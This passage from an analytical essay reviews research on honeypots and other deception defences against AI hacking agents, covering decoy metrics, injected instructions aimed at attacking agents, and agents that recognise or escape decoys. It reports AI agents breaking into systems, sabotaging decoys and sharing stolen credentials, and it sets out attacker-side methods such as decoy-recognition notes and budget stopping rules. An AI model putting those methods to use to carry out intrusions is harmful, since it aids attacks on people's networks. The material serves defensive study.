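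However, this was not a full test of Mantis. Mantis waits until the agent has broken into a decoy before injecting its instructions, because an agent is easier to steer once its attack appears to be succeeding. The 13 traps were mostly comments and other short pieces of text that an agent could read and then ignore. A decoy that lets the attack appear to succeed might still work.

### A decoy that grows as the agent explores

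AgentSnare is a decoy of this kind. A program in front of the real website passes requests through and edits the replies to include hints about a maintenance login. The hints appear in comments in the page's code, in HTTP headers and in the file that tells search engines which pages to skip. The login needs no password and leads to what looks like a command line on a Linux server.

Most of this server's contents are generated only when the agent asks for them. If the agent tries to read a configuration file, for example, a small language model receives the command, the session history, the facts established so far and a list of things that could plausibly come next. It then makes up a suitable file, which might contain the address of an internal database and a login for it.

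A second program checks the file before the agent sees it. The file must fit the command, agree with everything the agent has already seen and reveal nothing about the real system. If it fails, the agent gets an error message. Otherwise, the program records the file, the database and the account as facts, so the agent finds the same text if it reads the file again and finds the database if it tries to use it.

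This deals with all three weaknesses of the static traps. The decoy responds to what the agent is looking for, the information it presents passes the agent's checks, and each discovery leads to another.

To train the small model for this job, Wang and colleagues had a larger model write three possible answers to each command from a simulated attacker. They then simulated four next moves for each answer and chose the answer that most often kept the attacker in the decoy. They trained the small model on 24,807 of these choices.

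### What AgentSnare measured

The test used 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web vulnerabilities, and the same four models. Each agent had 200 tool calls per attempt and three attempts per application. If any of the three succeeded, the researchers counted that pair of model and application as exploited. This gave 60 pairs and 180 attempts against each interactive defence.

Besides break-ins, they measured what the decoy did to the attack:

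Delay = calls to the decoy ÷ all calls

Divert = calls to the decoy after the agent first enters it ÷ all calls after it first enters

Defuse = claims of success based on evidence from the decoy ÷ all valid claims of success

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, 90 of them in a decoy that it first enters on call 50. Delay is 90 ÷ 200, or 45%. Divert leaves out the first 50 calls, including the one that entered the decoy, so it is 89 ÷ 150, or 59%. If the agent claims success five times and four of the claims rest on fake files, Defuse is 80%. The name Delay is slightly misleading, because it measures a share of calls, not time.

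Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with two earlier honeypots behind the same fake login. Cowrie, which is widely used, has a fixed set of fake files. HoneyLLMd tracks the attacker's progress and uses a language model to generate its responses.

| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Exploited pairs out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
| 13 static traps | – | – | – | 29 |
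| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

AgentSnare absorbed half of all calls, and no agent broke into a real application. The contrast was clearest for Claude Opus 4.6, which exploited 13 of the 15 applications when they had no defence, seven with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare.

The counts are small enough for chance to matter. MiniMax M3 exploited one more application with HoneyLLMd than with no defence, and it's hard to see how the honeypot could have helped it. AgentSnare's count of zero is also uncertain. If AgentSnare had a one in ten chance of letting the attacker through in each of the 29 pairs that were exploitable without it, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successful exploits.

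### Did the lost calls stop the attacks?

Running out of calls is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all of the results. Cowrie received less than a sixth of the agents' calls, yet exploited pairs fell by a third.

An experiment with another attacker, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, supports the same conclusion. This agent exploited six of the 15 applications when there was no defence and none when AgentSnare was running. Wang and colleagues then replaced AgentSnare with a general-purpose model that improvised each answer, with no second program to keep the answers consistent. The share of calls absorbed fell by only 5.8 percentage points, or about 12 calls in 200, but the agent exploited four applications. The drop in absorbed calls seems too small to explain that increase.

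False success may explain more than budget use does, because an agent that believes it has found the secret has less reason to keep attacking the real application. In the main experiment, the agents made 724 valid claims of success against AgentSnare, and 648 of them rested on fake evidence. That left 76 claims that didn't, compared with 148 for HoneyLLMd and 209 for Cowrie.

A larger budget would help an agent that ran out of calls but might not help one that had stopped looking in the right place. It would be useful to know how many calls agents needed to break into undefended systems. If most needed fewer than 100, lost calls can't be the main reason AgentSnare worked.

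The false claims also create work for a human. The agents made about 3.6 of them per attempt, and someone has to find out that the stolen passwords don't work. An operator who attacks 200 organizations and reads only the results could spend a lot of time checking these claims. This extra work is the closest AgentSnare comes to sludge in its original sense.

### An attacker that looks for decoys, and the defender's bill

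The agents in the main experiment were not warned about decoys, so Wang and colleagues also tested Rouxii, an attacking agent that Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built to recognize honeypots. Checking whether a system is fake also takes calls, and Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, made 39.6% of its calls in AgentSnare's decoy, slightly more than the 37.7% for the unwarned GPT-5.4 agent.

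Rouxii based 78% of its claims on fake evidence, compared with 97% for the unwarned agent. It broke into none of the applications, but this is a weak test of protection because GPT-5.4 exploited only three of the 15 without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been a better model to warn, since it exploited 13 without one.

AgentSnare is fairly cheap to run. Its small model fits on one graphics card and typically responds in about 0.16 seconds, whether there is one attacker or 32. Wang and colleagues put the price per token at zero, which is correct for a model the defender runs itself but excludes the cost of the card and its electricity.

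Renting a model would cost the defender more. Trapping one agent takes about 134,000 tokens, which the researchers price at $0.72 to $3.61 on leading commercial models. If the attacker makes all 200 calls, about 100 go to the decoy and, at 4 cents each, cost the attacker about $4. A defender who rented the most expensive model could therefore spend nearly as much as the attacker wastes. With 32 agents in the decoy at once, the defender's bill would be between $81 and $485 an hour, and an attacker might send agents there to run it up.

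### Wasted tokens, successful attacks

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested a similar idea in *AgentTrap*, with much weaker results. They built a web application with two separate parts. One had a real flaw that let an attacker send commands to the database, and the other was a honeypot that ordinary users would be unlikely to find. They paired each of eight publicly available attacking agents with two models and ran every pairing three times under each defence.

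With static deception, the honeypot always gave the same misleading answer. With fixed escalation, it adapted its answers and launched a counterattack after three interactions. AgentTrap also adapts its answers, but bases the timing of its counterattack on the agent's behaviour.

According to Wang and colleagues, static deception was a simple and effective way to make the agents use more tokens and time. However, it did very little to protect the application. The table totals their results for each agent and shows how many attacks succeeded.

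| Defence | All agents (48 runs) | PentestGPT (6 runs) | CAI and PentestAgent (12 runs) | Other five agents (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| Static deception | 44 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Fixed escalation | 43 | 6 | 8 | 29 |
| AgentTrap | 38 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

Wasting an attacker's resources and preventing an intrusion are different outcomes, and a defence can achieve either without the other. Static deception raised the attackers' bills, but the agents still had enough resources to explore the honeypot and then break in, which they did in 44 of 48 runs. AgentTrap prevented more attacks but didn't consistently cost the attackers the most, because it is designed to steer an agent rather than keep it busy for as long as possible.

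AgentTrap's protection was also uneven. Seven of the ten attacks that failed against it came from CAI and PentestAgent, and the other five agents in the last column succeeded almost every time under every defence. With three runs per combination, a difference of one or two successes means little.

AgentTrap's counterattack also worked only against CAI and PentestAgent. It tries to get an agent to reveal a secret from its operator's own system, and it succeeded in nine of the 48 runs. Part of AgentTrap's protection may therefore depend on a measure that many defenders couldn't use. Pasquini and colleagues wrote of Mantis, which also has a counterattack, that hacking back raises ethical and legal concerns. *Say Shibboleth*, also by Pasquini and colleagues, calls methods that take over an attacker's machine a form of hacking back and says they aren't generally applicable. The attacking machine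 may also belong to someone else, as the hijacked one in the Hugging Face attack did.

### Why the two results differ

Attackers had no successes against AgentSnare but succeeded in 38 of 48 runs against AgentTrap. Task difficulty is probably the most important difference between the two studies. AgentTrap's attackers succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, so the flaw was evidently easy for them to find and use. AgentSnare's attackers exploited fewer than half of the pairs, even with three attempts at each.

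A simple model shows why this matters. Let n be the number of calls an agent needs to make to the real target, B the limit on its calls and s the share that decoys absorb. The agent has enough calls left to break in if

(1 − s) × B ≥ n

If an agent has a budget of B calls and its attack needs n of them, decoys can stop the attack just by using up calls only if they absorb a fraction of the budget greater than 1 − n ÷ B. With a budget of 200 calls, an attack that needs 150 fails once decoys take more than a quarter of the budget, but an attack that needs 10 still succeeds when they take 90%.

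The number of attempts can't explain the gap. AgentSnare counted a pair as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded, which favours the attacker. Scoring AgentTrap's results the same way makes its defence look weaker. All 16 combinations of agent and model succeeded at least once with no defence, and 14 still did with AgentTrap.

AgentSnare's lure was also stronger than AgentTrap's. AgentSnare offered a command line with no password on what looked like the application's own server, and advertised it throughout the website. An agent trying to take control of a server has good reason to look there first. AgentTrap put a suspicious page next to a page with a real flaw, and the agent could try either one just as easily.

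An agent can ignore decoys when the real weakness is more attractive. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), the test system leaked a genuine key on one page and had decoys on others. In both runs with decoys, a small model read the key, ignored every decoy and stole the protected records in six calls. The limit was 25 calls, so by the formula the decoys would have had to absorb more than 76% of that limit to stop it.

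Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the page with a fake one and tested another small model. With the real key there, the agent had stolen the records in all 20 runs. With the fake key, it used the key in 19 of 20 runs and never stole the records. It also never stole them in 20 runs where he just removed the page. Putting the bait in the agent's path made the agent take it, but removing the page was enough to stop the theft. These were tiny models attacking a single mock service, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger attackers.

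The attacking software may matter as well. AgentSnare's main experiment used PentestGPT with all four models, while AgentTrap used eight different agents. In AgentTrap's test, PentestGPT was the only agent that did worse under static deception, succeeding in two of six runs instead of five. Six runs are too few to show that PentestGPT is unusually easy to distract, but testing AgentSnare against the other seven agents would be useful.

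The attackers in the AgentSnare tests were also limited to 200 calls per attempt, while the AgentTrap paper describes no such limit. A limit makes a defence that wastes half of an agent's calls look more effective, because the agent can't make extra calls to compensate.

### If the limit isn't 200 calls

At one call every 20 seconds, an agent makes 200 calls in just over an hour. Agents can run for days, and an operator who wants to break into a particular network has little reason to stop after an hour.

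The next table assumes that an agent has to make 100 calls to the real target, and that each call costs 4 cents.

| Limit on calls | Cost if the agent uses them all | Share that decoys must absorb to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $8 | more than 50% |
| 400 | $16 | more than 75% |
| 2,000 | $80 | more than 95% |
| 10,000 | $400 | more than 99% |

If AgentSnare kept absorbing half of the calls, an operator could compensate by doubling the limit, at a cost of $8 per attempt. That is a minor expense if the network is worth thousands of dollars to the attacker, so the decoy would slow the attack but not prevent it.

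But the share may not stay the same. AgentSnare's decoy has no fixed size, and in the later stages of the attacks it received more calls than the real applications did. If an agent becomes more committed as it finds more, a longer run could mean more time in the decoy. It could also mean less, because the agent has more chances to find a contradiction, and stolen passwords that never lead to anything useful should eventually make it suspicious. Mantis's 30 rounds and AgentSnare's 200 calls are too few to show which effect is stronger.

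Limits can also make a decoy look better than it is. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, six agents shared a slow computer and took about five steps each before reaching their three-minute limit. They stole nothing, which he attributes to the time limit, not the defence. In another test, an agent found the real key in a system with no decoys but ran out of time while trying it at the wrong addresses.

An operator who removes the limit altogether risks a large bill. Suppose a decoy like Mantis's returns 3,000 folder names at a time and each line takes 25 tokens. One listing would then be 75,000 tokens and cost 60 cents to read on Fable 5.2. An agent that opened a new listing at every step would spend at least $600 in 1,000 steps, and an operator who was asleep wouldn't notice. The same listings would cost $7.50 on Haiku 5.5. They would cost very little on any model if the software cut long results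 short, as one of the agents in the Mantis experiment did.

So a token limit protects the operator from a large bill, but it also lets a decoy end the run. An operator would probably do best to run many agents with a moderate limit on each. That wouldn't help much against a decoy that fools every copy in the same way, and AgentSnare's attackers failed on all three attempts. But copies can share what they learn, as the agents at Hugging Face did. If one copy worked out that a server was fake, it could tell the rest, and the decoy would use up one agent's budget instead of hundreds.

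## Can an agent recognise a trap and leave it?

An agent that suspects a server is fake has to decide whether to carry on. Mathematicians call this kind of decision a stopping problem. The agent risks giving up a possible break-in if it leaves a genuine server, and wasting tokens if it stays on a decoy. It can decide without being sure which it has found, by judging whether the next few cents would be better spent on another machine.

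*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduces a stopping rule for an attacker with a fixed budget and tests it on 12 genuine computers with known flaws and eight decoys. The attacking agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had a token budget of $1 to $5 per run.

### A score that falls as the agent spends

The software around the agent scores every machine and picks the one with the highest score:

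score = b × V − (1 − b) × P − μ × s

Here b is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how genuine the machine looks from outside, and V is the severity of its known flaw on the same scale. P is a penalty for entering a decoy. Xie and colleagues set it at 0.438 because a cruder rule had lost 43.8 cents per decoy. The last term subtracts μ (mu) points for each dollar the agent has already spent on the machine (s), and μ starts at 10.

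Suppose one machine has b = 0.7 and V = 0.9, and another has b = 0.55 and V = 0.8. They start with scores of about 0.50 and 0.24, so the agent tries the first. If it spends three cents there without success, that machine's score drops to 0.20 and the agent moves to the other.

Counting past spending makes sense here, despite the usual advice to ignore money that is already gone, because a machine on which the agent has spent 30 cents without getting in is probably a decoy or too hard. μ is also supposed to rise when the agent spends too fast, but a step that costs five cents too much raises it only from 10 to 10.005, so in practice ten cents of spending cancels out even the best possible score.

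The spending term mattered more than any other part of the design. With it, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 genuine machines on a $5 budget. When Xie and colleagues removed it by setting μ to zero, the average fell to 0.33, and the agent made so little progress through the list that it never reached a decoy.

### What recognizing a decoy was worth

After breaking into a machine, the agent ran a second check on whether the machine was genuine. Without any check, it lost 50 cents per decoy. A cruder rule stopped the agent in half the decoys, but only after it had spent 37.6 cents in each, so the average loss fell just to 43.8 cents. The full check identified all eight decoys, with an average loss of 4.2 cents.

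The table shows how many genuine machines the agent broke into, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Full policy | Equal share for each machine | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

At $1 the policy made no difference, because the first break-in typically cost 90 cents or more. At $5 the full policy produced 11 break-ins over the three runs, and random choice produced seven.

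Most of that advantage probably came from dividing money well among the genuine machines, not from recognising decoys. At $5, the random attacker lost 20 cents per run to decoys and the full policy lost 18 cents. Both entered 58% of the decoys, at about 4 cents each, so the random attacker seems to have had the same check. A better measure of how much recognition helped is the full policy without its second check, which averaged 2.66 break-ins instead of 3.66.

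These are small numbers from an old model. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and it could break into only four of the twelve genuine machines, so no policy could have scored above four. The decoys were simple, mostly imitations of login and web services. The second check was perfect only because Xie and colleagues had barred the decoys from making outside connections and allowed the genuine machines to make them. Owners do restrict decoys this way, so that intruders can't use them to attack others. But many companies also restrict their real servers, and there the check would reject genuine targets.

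### Caps that don't require recognition

An operator can limit the damage without recognizing any decoys by capping how much the agent may spend or how often it may repeat an action. The relevant research comes from work on protecting ordinary agents. A company's agent may query an outside service that an attacker has taken over, and the service may return long, plausible answers that each call for another request. That agent is in much the same position as an intruder in a decoy.

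Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain why the cost grows so fast. If every answer adds T tokens to the history and the software keeps them all, then over N calls to the model the agent reads

N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

tokens of old answers. With 20 calls and 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 1.9 million tokens. They would cost $15.20 on Fable 5.2 at the full input price, but only $1.86 with the discount for recently read input. In the researchers' 243 test sessions, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents.

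Their defence caps the size of each prompt, its growth from one step to the next, the number of repeated calls and the total spend. It stopped all 41 attacks they replayed against it. They also tested ways to shrink the history. On tasks that needed earlier answers, the agent completed 10 of 12 with one provider's model and 11 of 12 with another's when the software shortened those answers. When the software deleted them, the agent completed 2 of 12 with each model.

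Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cap can also cut off a long job that is going well. In a live test, all 20 harmless tasks finished under their caps, but each task had only four steps, while an intrusion may have hundreds.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) gives each part of a job its own token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying or changing its plan. A part that runs out can draw on a shared reserve, which can't be refilled. Software outside the agent enforces both limits, so text in a decoy can't make the agent exceed them.

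An intruder could copy these budgets, but not the whole design. Chen and colleagues' system counts part of a job as finished only when trusted software has confirmed the result, for instance in the company's own order records. An intruder has no trusted records of somebody else's network, so a budget would limit the loss, but the agent still couldn't tell whether it was making progress.

The cap also can't be lower than the cost of a real break-in. Suppose a break-in costs $1 and a network has nine decoys for every vulnerable machine. An agent that can't tell them apart, and gives up on each decoy after $1, spends $10 per break-in on average. An agent that can identify each decoy with a 4.2-cent check spends $1.38. Making real machines harder to break into therefore also makes an agent spend more on decoys, as long as it can't recognize them.

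### Recognition depends on what the agent knows

The decoy-aware agent Rouxii identified far more decoys when it had notes on how to recognise known decoy products. Cordeiro and colleagues ran it with and without the notes, on the same three open-weight models and against the same machines. With only the raw results of its scans, the agent correctly identified 189 of 1,008 decoys, or 19%. With the notes as well, it identified 979, or 97%.

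Both versions had collected the relevant evidence almost every time, but without the notes the models usually couldn't interpret it. The notes made the biggest difference for decoys that imitate industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%. They also made the agent less likely to reject a real target. It mistook a genuine login service for a decoy once in 142 cases with the notes, compared with seven times without them.

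Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the prompt framed the evidence. This explanation understates how much the notes revealed, since they covered the products in the test. The experiment shows that an agent can use a list of known decoys, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can recognise decoys that aren't on the list. Wang and colleagues designed AgentSnare to adapt to the attacker's actions, so it presumably has fewer fixed features to list.

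Many decoys in use are easy to detect, though. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 of them on the internet by sending each a single packet. Their owners had not updated 27% of them for at least 31 months.

An agent can also get stuck without being fooled. PentestGPT, which had no notes, reached no usable verdict on 626 of the 1,008 decoys. Its general-purpose tools couldn't use the industrial protocols, so it kept probing connections that never responded. Its longest run took 149 minutes, compared with about five for Rouxii without notes. Real industrial equipment would probably have delayed it in the same way, and better tools would solve the problem.

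Decoys run by language models are harder for agents to recognise than decoys that follow fixed rules. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) told four agents that they might be facing a decoy and could leave if they thought so. The researchers also told the agents to give up if they couldn't reach their goal, and capped each run at $10. The agents spotted most of the fixed-rule decoys, but only 24% of those in which a language model wrote the replies. They sent the language-model decoys 78.5 requests on average, compared with 30.7 for the others.

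When the agents did become suspicious, they repeatedly cited slow replies and timeouts. The language models typically took between 3 and 14 seconds to answer. Adding deliberate delays to a decoy may therefore help agents recognise it. However, Vero and colleagues found no clear link between a decoy's speed and how often agents detected it.

### Naming the trap and attacking it anyway

Agents don't always avoid the traps they recognise. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports a test of 21 models on 174 file listings, web logs and similar snapshots. The models had to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. They chose to attack 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study.

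Models that named a trap in their reasoning still attacked it 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned traps in 10% of its reasoning and attacked 68% of them.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily a working agent would be fooled. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn without tools or memory. Choosing a trap used up no budget and set off no alarm, so a model had little reason to leave out a doubtful item.

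An agent may do well to try a suspected trap even when its mistakes have consequences. Suppose it thinks a password has a 5% chance of being genuine, the access would be worth $100, and trying it costs 4 cents. The expected gain is about $5, so trying is worthwhile unless a false password would raise an alarm that costs the operator more than about $5. Losing one target may matter little to an operator with 200 others, but it would matter a great deal to a group that has spent months getting into a single ministry.

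Some attacks on known decoys are deliberate. Rouxii's models proposed attacking 21% of the machines they had identified as decoys, but Cordeiro and colleagues had given them the option to sabotage decoys by disabling them or corrupting the data they record.

The white paper also found that the traps, which had drawn people away from real weaknesses, didn't do the same to the models, which tended to mark both the traps and the weaknesses. So a decoy beside a real flaw may protect very little. An agent may also leave the decoy alone, as the small model did in Ghifiardi's test when it took the genuine key and ignored every decoy.

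An agent may also leave too late. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that sends all of a visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the website once it has confirmed that the visitor is an attacker. If the agent then leaves the decoy and returns to its original plan, it will be attacking the copy.

### Leaving the real target

An agent that suspects a trap can abandon a real target. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes tests in an Amazon cloud environment by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. One of its traps was a forged security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Without added traps, agents running on four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs. With the report, they did so in two of 40. Some took the report as accurate and stopped early, although the real weaknesses were still there.

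A plain warning may have a similar effect. According to hrbrmstr, Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers and found that telling them there might be decoys sharply cut their success.

Vero and colleagues found no such drop. Claude Code broke into 98.8% of the genuine vulnerable applications with a warning and 92.5% without one, and the other three agents showed no consistent change. Each agent had one application and one goal, so it had nothing safer to switch to. An agent that can choose among many targets has more opportunity to abandon a real one, which may explain the different findings.

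People have trouble leaving a target for other reasons. Someone who has worked on a server all afternoon may not want to admit the time is lost, and several professional testers blamed their own mistakes when decoys defeated them. An agent may have no such feelings and still fail to stop. GPT-4o kept following a loop of files after identifying it, and o3-mini made almost no progress through the list of machines without a penalty for past spending.

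An operator can correct this kind of persistence with a spending limit. Making the agent less credulous is harder, because it still has to rely on what the defender lets it see. Human intruders have the same problem, though they may be more likely to distrust an easily found list of the company's traps.

### Which kinds of friction wear off

Hidden instructions are losing their effect fastest, because developers are building resistance into the models and, as Pasquini and colleagues note, into the software around them. Such instructions can also backfire. When Vero and colleagues had their decoys try to inject instructions, the agents detected 50% of the decoys instead of 24%, and sent them an average of 49 requests instead of 78.5.

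Standard decoys can stop working as soon as somebody writes down how to recognize them, even if the model hasn't improved. Rouxii's notes did this for models small enough to run on an operator's own hardware. Defenders can regain some of the advantage, but only if they change their decoys after installing them.

Obvious bait seems to be losing its effect more slowly. Prinos and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, which is a fair conclusion across all 21 models. But within two model families, later versions attacked fewer traps. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked 92% of them, Opus 4.7 attacked 77% and Opus 4.8 attacked 73%. GPT-5.4 attacked 82% and GPT-5.5 attacked 72%. All of these rates are still about twice the human rate or more.

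Tracebit also reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. With all nine of its traps in place, the four models that had believed the forged report reached no objective in any of their 40 runs. Claude Opus reached an objective in 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's Astra in 8 of 10. Decoys that improvise consistent answers may stay effective longer than fixed ones, because defenders can upgrade the model that writes the answers. However, nobody has published a test of AgentSnare against an attacker as strong as Astra.

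Rate limits and lockouts work even when an agent recognises them. An agent that knows an account will lock after 100 wrong guesses still gets only 100. Better models can weaken such limits only by needing fewer attempts or by finding a way in that the limits don't cover.

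## What does delay give the defender if the attacker does not tire?

The operator of an unattended agent loses very little by waiting out a delay, but the delay still gives the defender more time to detect and remove the intruder. How much that time helps depends on how quickly the defender detects intrusions.

### A race between delay and detection

Andrew Lohn, who has studied layered defences at the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, describes this race mathematically. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, distinguishes two reasons to put several defences in an intruder's way. With a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one of them holds. With a delay strategy, every defence may fail, as long as breaking them takes the intruder so long that the defender finds it first. For the second strategy, Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives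 the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Here λ (lambda) is the detection rate, which is one divided by the average time the defender takes to discover an intruder. The symbol τ (tau) is the time an intruder needs to get past one defence, n is the number of defences and N is the number of attempts. In this model, discovering an intruder also means removing it.

Suppose the defender takes an hour on average to discover an intruder, and each defence takes an hour to break. Then λτ is 1, and the intruder has a 37% chance of passing one defence unnoticed. Its chance of passing ten unnoticed is 0.0045%. The table shows what happens over many attempts.

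| Situation | λτ | n | N | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Each defence takes twice as long to break | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0002% |
| Attacks run ten times faster, detection doesn't | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| Both run ten times faster, so attackers fit in ten times as many attempts | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 36% |
| The same, with three more defences | 1 | 13 | 10,000 | 2% |
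| The defender never detects anything | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% |

The formula has no term for the attacker's patience or costs. An added hour therefore helps the defender as much against a tireless agent as against a person who tires, unless λ is zero, in which case the delay only postpones the breach.

Lohn emphasizes that a few more defences can make up for enormous increases in the number or speed of attacks. That is true if detection speeds up as much as the attacks do. If only the attacks run ten times faster, the defender needs 100 defences instead of ten to get back to 4%.

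Published figures suggest that λτ is often far below 1. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move on from the first machine they entered, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median intrusion it investigated went undiscovered for 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The two companies studied different sets of intrusions, and Mandiant attributes much of the rise to spies and North Korean IT workers, who try to stay hidden. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no common measure of the speed of attack and defence. But even if defenders took only a day on average to discover the fast criminals, an intruder that spent 29 minutes on each of ten defences would have an 82% chance of passing them all.

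Friction gives slow defenders very little. A defender who takes a day on average to catch an intruder has a 4% chance of doing so during an added hour of delay, compared with 99.8% for a defender who takes ten minutes on average.

Defenders who rely on minor alerts also have less time to respond than they used to. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

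An agent's patience can matter indirectly, because it makes hiding cheap. Lohn points out that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. If an alert fires at ten failed logins an hour, an agent can make nine. A month at that pace would be expensive for a human intruder but costs an unattended agent's operator hardly anything. The slower pace gives the defender more time, but it also reduces λ, possibly to zero.

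Running many copies, by contrast, shortens τ. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the defender finds intruders. If someone reads the logs once a day, a hundred copies may finish before anybody looks. But if every suspicious action has some chance of raising an alarm, the copies set off about as many alarms as one agent would, only sooner.

### Attackers that learn, and attackers that share

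Lohn's second model counts attempts instead of hours. Each attacker keeps trying until it breaks a defence, remembers how it did so and moves on to the next. If each try has probability p of breaking a defence, the attacker fails n(1 − p) ÷ p times on average before breaking all n defences. If each try goes unnoticed with probability u, the chance of going unnoticed throughout is u raised to that average number of failures.

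In his example there are 15 defences, each of which takes 20 tries on average, and the defender notices 5% of tries. An attacker then fails 285 times on average. The chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.4%. Doubling either the number of defences or the detection rate would lower that chance to around one in 50 million or less. Halving the detection rate would make a breach practically certain.

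The 4.4% figure is too low, because Lohn calculates it as if every attacker needed exactly the average number of tries. About 2% of attackers would be lucky enough to get through all 15 defences with no more than 150 failures, and each of those has at least a one in 2,200 chance of going unnoticed. Averaging over every possible number of tries gives a 99% chance of a breach. Lohn's broader point still holds, since 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the chance back to about 4%.

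The assumption that attackers don't share what they learn is harder to justify for AI agents. Lohn reasons that attackers would be reluctant to share because defenders could be listening. This makes sense for rival criminals, but copies of an agent that work for the same operator have no such reason to hold back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared credentials on a message board. The ARTEX framework stores what its agents find in a database. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* tested ARTEX on a series of websites and found that it looked up records from other tasks in 147 of 176 runs.

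Sharing progress greatly changes the result if the defender only removes intruders. If each agent continues from where the last one was caught, the group needs about 285 failed tries in total, rather than 285 for each agent. At a 5% detection rate, it loses about 14 agents and then succeeds, whereas most of the 100,000 separate attackers in Lohn's model fail.

Lohn avoids this by assuming that the defender repairs every broken defence after each detection, for instance by resetting passwords and patching software. That repair matters as much as the detection. His model is also pessimistic in one way, because it ignores that resetting a password after one attack would also stop every other attacker who had found it.

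Defences are also rarely independent. In his 2019 paper, Lohn represents this with a factor f, which multiplies the chance of failure for each defence after the first. If f is 1.5, the 4% chance at the top of the table becomes 83%. An administrator's password that works on every server would make later defences more likely to fail, since an intruder who has it needs almost no time to get past them.

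### Decoys that slow and decoys that raise the alarm

Experiments with decoys show that much depends on how the defender responds. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested decoys on virtual networks of 20 to 50 machines. Its main attackers were five scripts, not AI agents. One script followed the steps of the 2017 Equifax breach, another imitated the ransomware group DarkSide, and a third knew the network's layout in advance.

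Passive decoys mostly just delayed the scripts. On the network modelled on Equifax's, a combination of fake machines, credentials and data slowed the Equifax script by 49%. It slowed the script that already had the network's layout by only 2.5%, because that script stole the real data before it touched anything fake. Most of the attacks still succeeded. The researchers then made the defence respond when a machine contacted a decoy. It restored both to a clean earlier state, which erased the intruder's foothold and stopped many of the attacks.

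Better detection made a large difference with the same ten fake machines and 50 fake credentials. Singer and colleagues added software that records what programs do on each machine, so the defence could recognize when an attacker used a decoy. On the Equifax network, the share of goals the DarkSide script achieved fell from 99% to zero. On a network modelled on Colonial Pipeline's, it fell only from 100% to 40%.

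In the same study, an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of ten under each of three decoy strategies. When decoys were present, it spent about 90% of its commands on them. But an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. The agent also failed every time against decoys with no response attached, so this test can't show whether the response mattered.

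### Cutting off an agent that takes the bait

Ghifiardi connected a decoy to automatic revocation, so the system withdraws a client's access as soon as the client sets off an alarm. In his main test, removing the leak was enough to stop every theft, so the fake key prevented no more, but it did identify the attacker. The agent used the fake key in 19 of 20 runs, and each time the gateway in front of the service cut off that client for 15 minutes. In the other run, the agent tried a credential that the gateway didn't recognize and then ran out of turns.

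The agent in Ghifiardi's earlier test ignored every decoy and never set off an alarm. Its λ was zero, so slowing it down would only have postponed the theft.

Revocation can be fast. In a separate test on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi gave an attacking client a valid key and had it log in to a decoy server. The service refused the client's next export of records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. The gateway revoked the client's access 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login, so much of the 303 milliseconds was overhead. Afterwards, all 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded.

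This was a single scripted run. The attacker's valid key worked until the attacker touched the decoy, so an attacker that copied the records before exploring would get away with them.

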